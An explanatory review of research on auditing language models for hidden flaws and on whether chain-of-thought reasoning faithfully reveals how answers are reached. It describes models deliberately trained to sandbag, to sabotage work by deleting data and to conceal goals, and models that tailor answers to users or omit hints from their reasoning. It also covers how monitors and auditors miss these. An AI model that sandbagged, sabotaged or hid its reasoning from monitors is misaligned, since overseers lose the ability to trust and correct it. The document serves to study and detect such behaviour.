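Testing a tool by itself can overstate how much it helps an auditor. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), oracles matched or beat the best question-only methods on two of three tasks for drawing out hidden knowledge. But when an automated auditor used them on AuditBench, they did worse than the best question-only tools. The auditor may explain some of this gap, since Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model now available and a stronger one might use the same evidence better.

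The best published result on AuditBench comes from *Introspection Adapters* (2026). Shenoy, Yang and colleagues planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one model, then trained a single small set of extra weights, the adapter, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. When they attached the adapter to the AuditBench models, which it had not been trained on, the auditor succeeded 59 per cent of the time. They report 53 per cent for the next-best tool and 44 per cent for the best internal one. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 per cent for text completion with a helper, so the adapter's lead over questioning may be very small.

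On a replica of the model with the hidden objective, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 planted behaviours, whereas the model's answers without it revealed two. The adapter never stated the objective behind them, which is a serious gap for process validation because the objective explains the behaviours and would help predict new ones.

### Audits that included sound models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, and auditors aren't penalized for wrong guesses, so its success rates have no matching false alarm rate. Two other exercises also included models without planted flaws, and they got opposite results.

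*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute exercise on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A team was given five models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three were sound but had harmless oddities, such as switching languages. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations, the team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and accused all three sound models. In a second phase, with 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, it caught the sandbagger it had missed but got only two of the five right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

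Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two sound versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each sound model.

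The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but averaging the scores and summarizing thousands of transcripts in a report hid them. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

This was an easier task than the British one. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the sabotaging models to hide the sabotage, and one of them wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotage. The researcher also knew what kind of flaw to look for, which was a great advantage in the image experiments too. But the audit was realistic in one respect, because it found sabotage even in models that sabotaged fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary users' coding tasks.

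### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

A developer who plants a flaw usually trains a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which may leave unusually clear traces. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They made 61 small models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that different versions of a quirk appeared about equally often.

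With an activation oracle, an automated investigator identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average, but only 10.8 per cent of the time when the model's makers had built the quirk into one of the ordinary stages of training. Natural flaws probably arise in a way closer to this, so the usual benchmarks may overstate how well such tools would find them. However, the ranking of training methods varied by quirk and sometimes by base model.

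Most of the tools also worked better when they could compare the altered model with the original, which lacked the quirk. A frontier system that develops a flaw during its main training often has no earlier version without the flaw.

Careless planting can also make a flaw harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) show in *How to train your model organism* that narrow training often damages a model's other abilities. They re-examined 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues with the logit lens, a simple tool that translates activations from a middle layer into words. The tool revealed a model's quirk better when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool may fail on a benchmark because the test model is damaged. It isn't clear whether this error or the opposite one, making flaws too easy to find, is larger across existing benchmarks.

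Wang and colleagues also planted flaws in medical reasoning, which are more relevant to process validation than most of AuditBench's bad habits. One model leaned towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, another towards aggressive treatment when the patient was young, and a third towards low doses when the patient was Asian. An automated auditor's success in finding these biases again correlated with how well training had preserved the model's other qualities.

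### From small models to frontier systems

Szablewski and colleagues studied models with about a billion parameters, and AuditBench's main models have 70 billion. The version of Sonnet 4.5 that Treutlein and colleagues used was near the frontier when they tested it, but much stronger models have since appeared.

At least one tool worked better on larger models when tested. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters to help three sizes of the same open model describe their own behaviour. On familiar kinds of behaviour, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 per cent at 14 billion. Without adapters, it stayed below 10 per cent at every size. The adapters did much worse on unfamiliar flaws. In a separate experiment with the 14-billion-parameter model, an adapter trained on five categories of behaviour described AuditBench's flaws correctly only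 10.0 per cent of the time, and adding two more categories did not help.

The trend may not hold for a frontier system. A larger model may describe itself better, but it may also be better at recognising an audit, as Opus 4.6 appeared to be on coding tests.

### How often sound models raise an alarm

Studies that count false alarms show why the detection rate alone is not enough. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a tool that describes in words how training has changed a model. Each test model had one correct word for the tool to find. The tool did especially well on the model whose word was "book", but it also used "book" in 40 per cent of its descriptions of other models. Much of its apparent success therefore came from producing the word regardless of which model it was describing.

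Introspection adapters have a similar weakness. The adapter described some form of sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of its responses about the two sandbagging models from the British exercise, and in 15.8 per cent of its responses about AuditBench models, which were not sandbagging. This difference is a real signal, and the British team had found none it could rely on, but any one response is weak evidence. When the adapter was used on the base model, which had no planted behaviour, many of its reports were false and drawn from its training examples.

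Fixing the false alarm rate in advance makes results easier to compare. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested an activation oracle this way on eight models that falsely denied having a hidden goal. With the threshold set for each model so that the oracle wrongly flagged 2 per cent of cases, it caught 6 per cent of one model's lies and between 13 and 99 per cent for the other seven. The oracle was an early version from Transluce, an AI research lab, and was trained on the original model's activations rather than those of the eight test models, which may explain some of its misses.

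Suppose one denial in ten is a lie. An alarm raises the chance that a denial is a lie from 10 per cent to about 85 per cent if the check detects 99 per cent of lies, but only to 25 per cent if it detects 6 per cent. An auditor with a new model does not know which detection rate applies.

The false alarm rate is also very uncertain, because these tests include few sound models. Bolaños and colleagues had no false alarms on five clean classifiers, but at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could still be as high as 45 per cent. For the two sound models in Anthropic's sabotage audit, the limit is 78 per cent. To show that an audit falsely flags fewer than one sound model in twenty, a developer would need to run it on about 60 sound models without a false alarm.

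## Written reasoning as evidence of how an answer was reached

Many language models now write a chain of thought before they answer, and an auditor can read it without access to the weights. Whether the written steps are valid is a separate question from whether they produced the answer. If a language model attributes Model B's refusals to the applicants' debts, each written step can be valid even though Model B based the refusals on postcode. Another model might miscalculate a debt ratio of 0.55 as 0.45 and refuse the applicant because of that number. Its text would accurately describe how it reached the right decision, even though one of the steps is wrong.

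### Grading each step or only the answer

Developers who want valid reasoning steps can grade each step during training, which is called process supervision. Outcome supervision grades only the final answer. In either case, developers usually train a reward model to predict the grades and then use it to score new solutions.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on primary-school maths problems. It counted how many final answers were wrong, and how many solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step.

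| System | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier results (two different systems) | 16.8% | 14.0% |
| Trained on answer grades only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Trained to imitate human-written steps | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then an answer-graded reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then a step-graded reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The two kinds of supervision gave similar final accuracy but different rates of faulty reasoning. But the fall in that rate from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent doesn't measure the effect of step grading alone. The system that reached 3.4 per cent learned from human-written steps, a form of process supervision, but its reward model learned only from final answers. The step-graded version did about as well, given how often the people checking the solutions disagreed about what counted as an error.

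Uesato and colleagues were surprised that the reward model trained on answer grades agreed more closely with people's grades of the steps than with those answer grades. In simple arithmetic, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so recognising good steps may be the easiest way to predict whether the answer is right. They warn that this may not hold for other kinds of problem.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved to harder maths and had people grade 800,000 steps. Their reward model estimated the chance that each step was correct and multiplied these chances to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.95 give a score of 0.60, but lowering one of them to 0.3 cuts it to 0.19. On questions from recent exams, the highest-scoring of 100 solutions was right 72.9 per cent of the time with step grading and 63.8 per cent with answer grading. The two reward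 models had trained on different data, but step grading also did better in a smaller comparison with matched data. Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

Both experiments used models that are now far out of date, and later results for training with step grading are mixed. *Hard2Verify* (2025) describes its advantage over answer grading as limited. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for steps supported by the documents they had been given. Supported steps earned more credit than unsupported ones when the answer was right and lost less when it was wrong. The share of supported steps rose by 31.1 per cent on the kind of question used in training and by 6.5 per cent on other kinds. On questions like those used in training, correct answers rose by 1.6 percentage points on average over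 earlier methods, and wrong answers, excluding refusals, fell by 4.7 points. On other tasks, such as maths problems, accuracy rose by more than 10 points on average. Output validation would detect these changes in the answers but not the increase in supported steps.

### Correct answers with flawed derivations

AI systems now write proofs so long that having people grade every step is impractical. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to grade the steps instead. A model writes each step in English alongside a formal version, and the first step that Lean rejects is marked wrong, as is every step after it. A second model discards proofs that failed only because of the formal syntax.

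They then asked three Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to grade the English steps of 200 proofs, half of them flawed. The models graded every step correctly on 71.7 to 80.3 per cent of the proofs. All four made grading errors on the same 26 proofs, though some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. When another model reviewed 60 steps marked as mathematical errors, it judged 26 of those steps sound.

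Physics has no equivalent of Lean, so in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) relied on physicists and a debate between language models to find the first false step, if any, in 237 solutions to very hard exam questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step, but the argument for the answer depended on that step in only two. One of those two solutions was for a question about whether a mute raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency of a violin. The model correctly answered that the mute lowers it, but argued that this was because the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass.

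In the other 22 solutions, the model had corrected the mistake, made it in a side remark, or made a numerical slip too small to affect the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found a similar pattern by mapping which steps of a text rely on which others. Nearly 80 per cent of the erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer, and only 14.4 per cent led to a wrong one. A validator who only counted false steps would reject many sound arguments.

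A model can also reach a correct answer through a step that ignores the evidence. In *GRACE* (2026), 49.5 per cent of the texts with at least one step that departed from the supplied documents still reached the right answer. Sometimes the model had used a remembered fact that happened to agree with the documents. If the documents had been newer than the model's training data, relying on memory could have produced a wrong answer.

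Yeadon and colleagues also tested eight language models as graders. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, flagged 73 per cent of the flawed solutions and passed 96 per cent of the sound ones when it wasn't given the correct answer. Giving the graders the correct answer made them look much better overall, but it didn't help them find errors in the 24 solutions that reached that answer.

The researchers then told seven of the graders that each solution's wrong answer was correct. Fable 5 flagged only 19 per cent of these solutions, compared with 83 per cent when it was given no answer. In more than half the cases where a grader had previously located the exact error, it now passed the solution. The graders were relying heavily on the final answer, so a validator who wants the steps checked should withhold the known answer. The known answer may also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues judged it wrong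 or physically defective in 16 of the 99 exam questions they reviewed.

### The inserted-hint test

Even a flawless derivation may have played no part in producing the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, describes a different method of addition from the one it uses. Researchers often overlook this possibility. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, the share was 38 per cent.

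*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes written reasoning as faithful only if information from the prompt reaches the answer through that reasoning rather than bypassing it. The text must contain enough to determine the answer, and the model must need the text to produce that answer. Model B's explanation meets only the first condition, because the debt ratio is enough to justify the refusal but the model never used it.

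The most common test gives a model a reason for its answer that the tester knows about. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

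The result is an admission rate:

admission rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers)

Young's test follows a widely cited 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time in that experiment, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. In Young's own test, the rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the variation between models.

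How often the models' written reasoning disclosed the use of a hint depended heavily on the type of hint. The rate was 79.4 per cent for a leaked answer key, but only 35.5 per cent when the hint was that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation. An auditor who tested only one type could place far too much or too little confidence in the written reasoning.

Admission rates also depend on how the tester measures them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Even on the same texts, two ways of judging gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B rates of 68.3 and 98.9 per cent. An admission rate is therefore useful for comparing models within one experiment but means little by itself.

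*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models in August, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. It replaced exam hints with signs of what the user would like to hear. In one scenario, a user asks about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model sees either a summary of the user's politics or raw material, such as emails, that reveals them. This information appears in the user's message or in a software tool's output.

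Gema and colleagues checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is a stricter test than checking whether it mentioned the user's preference. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, and less often when the preference came from a tool rather than a message. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for one of the OLMo models. This matters for AI agents because they get much of their information from tools.

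Reading the reasoning also did little to help catch tailored answers. GPT-5.6-Luna, acting as a monitor, detected them with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73. Adding the reasoning to its other inputs raised the AUC by at most 0.02, with no detectable gain when the preference came from a tool. The study did not include closed frontier systems, so their rates may differ.

Other tests change the reasoning instead of the prompt. If a tester cuts the reasoning short and the model still gives the same answer, it probably didn't need the part that was removed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. None of these tests is definitive. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that nobody has a gold-standard measure of faithfulness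 where the model's true reasoning is unknown.

### When a model has to write its steps down

Most inserted hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, argues that tests using such hints therefore understate how informative the chain of thought is. On this view, the chain of thought is more like scratch paper than a report. When a task is too hard for the model to do without writing, it has to do part of the computation in the text, so the text is informative even if it leaves things out.

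METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested this with maths problems that the models had failed in ten out of ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers that a model was unlikely to guess, so a correct answer meant the model had used a clue. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002, so the model had to count 54 characters and add. METR also measured how well each model could solve each clue without written reasoning, and found that no model needed it for the three simple hints copied from earlier tests.

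In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning to solve, METR found only three where a model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps it took to solve it. This standard is looser than Young's, because a model that worked through the clue's arithmetic but claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream would pass. When METR counted a run as faithful only if the model mentioned the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues.

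METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the model's reasoning and output, and had it judge whether the model had used a clue. It correctly flagged 99.3 per cent of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those without one. It did almost as well on clues that needed no written reasoning. The set-up probably helped, because a correct answer to an impossible problem looks suspicious if no real derivation comes before it. A loan decision offers no such sign, since a model can nearly always write a plausible calculation about debts. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and acknowledges that this may have led them to mention the clues more often.

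The design of transformers gives a more general reason to expect written reasoning to be informative. Information passes up through the layers once for each token, and a result from the last layer can get back to the first only through the token the model writes. A long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of basic operations, each waiting for the one before, that a model can perform between one readable point and the next. Operations that can run side by side count once. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, for example, because four pairs become two pairs and then one. For the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models that they analysed, the depth is at most

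4,370 + 8 × log₂ *T*

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length of 32,768 tokens, this gives 4,490. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight operations to the limit. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the limit is 11,662.

These limits apply to arithmetic, not to steps of human reasoning, so they do not show which tasks a model must write out. They are more useful for comparing model designs. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that its version of the measure has grown slowly in open models over recent years and mostly follows the number of layers. Changes in the design of those models have therefore done little to weaken the argument from necessary steps.

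This argument is weaker for spurious cues than for elaborate behaviour, such as planning sabotage over many steps. Model B's rule is a single comparison, and a language model that refused people because of their postcode could apply it without writing anything. More capable models may also solve problems without writing out the steps that earlier models had to write down. Training that rewards how the reasoning looks can make the text less informative, because a model may learn to satisfy the grader without reasoning any better, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns.

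### Computation that never reaches the text

Anyone who can read a model's reasoning can check it, and a larger model's reasoning is no harder to check unless the subject is harder. Another language model can do much of the reading. But the auditor needs the full text, because the reply shown to users can leave out much of what the reasoning reveals. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had changed. In 55.4 per cent of them, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the visible reply.

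Networks that read X-rays, forecast the weather or score loans from a table of numbers usually write no reasoning. A language model also does a lot of unwritten computation within each pass through its layers, such as Haiku's diagnosis of preeclampsia.

New designs could hide more of a model's reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that in a recurrent network, which carries its internal state from one token to the next, the longest hidden chain can grow in proportion to the length of the text, while in an ordinary transformer it grows only with the logarithm of that length. Some researchers have proposed models that feed their activations back in as "thoughts" without turning them into words. If nobody can interpret those activations, the hidden chain can span all of the model's thinking. A lasting memory that people cannot read would remove the limit on the chain's length.

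A developer can work out a planned model's depth before training it. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report this depth alongside direct tests of how much the reasoning text reveals.
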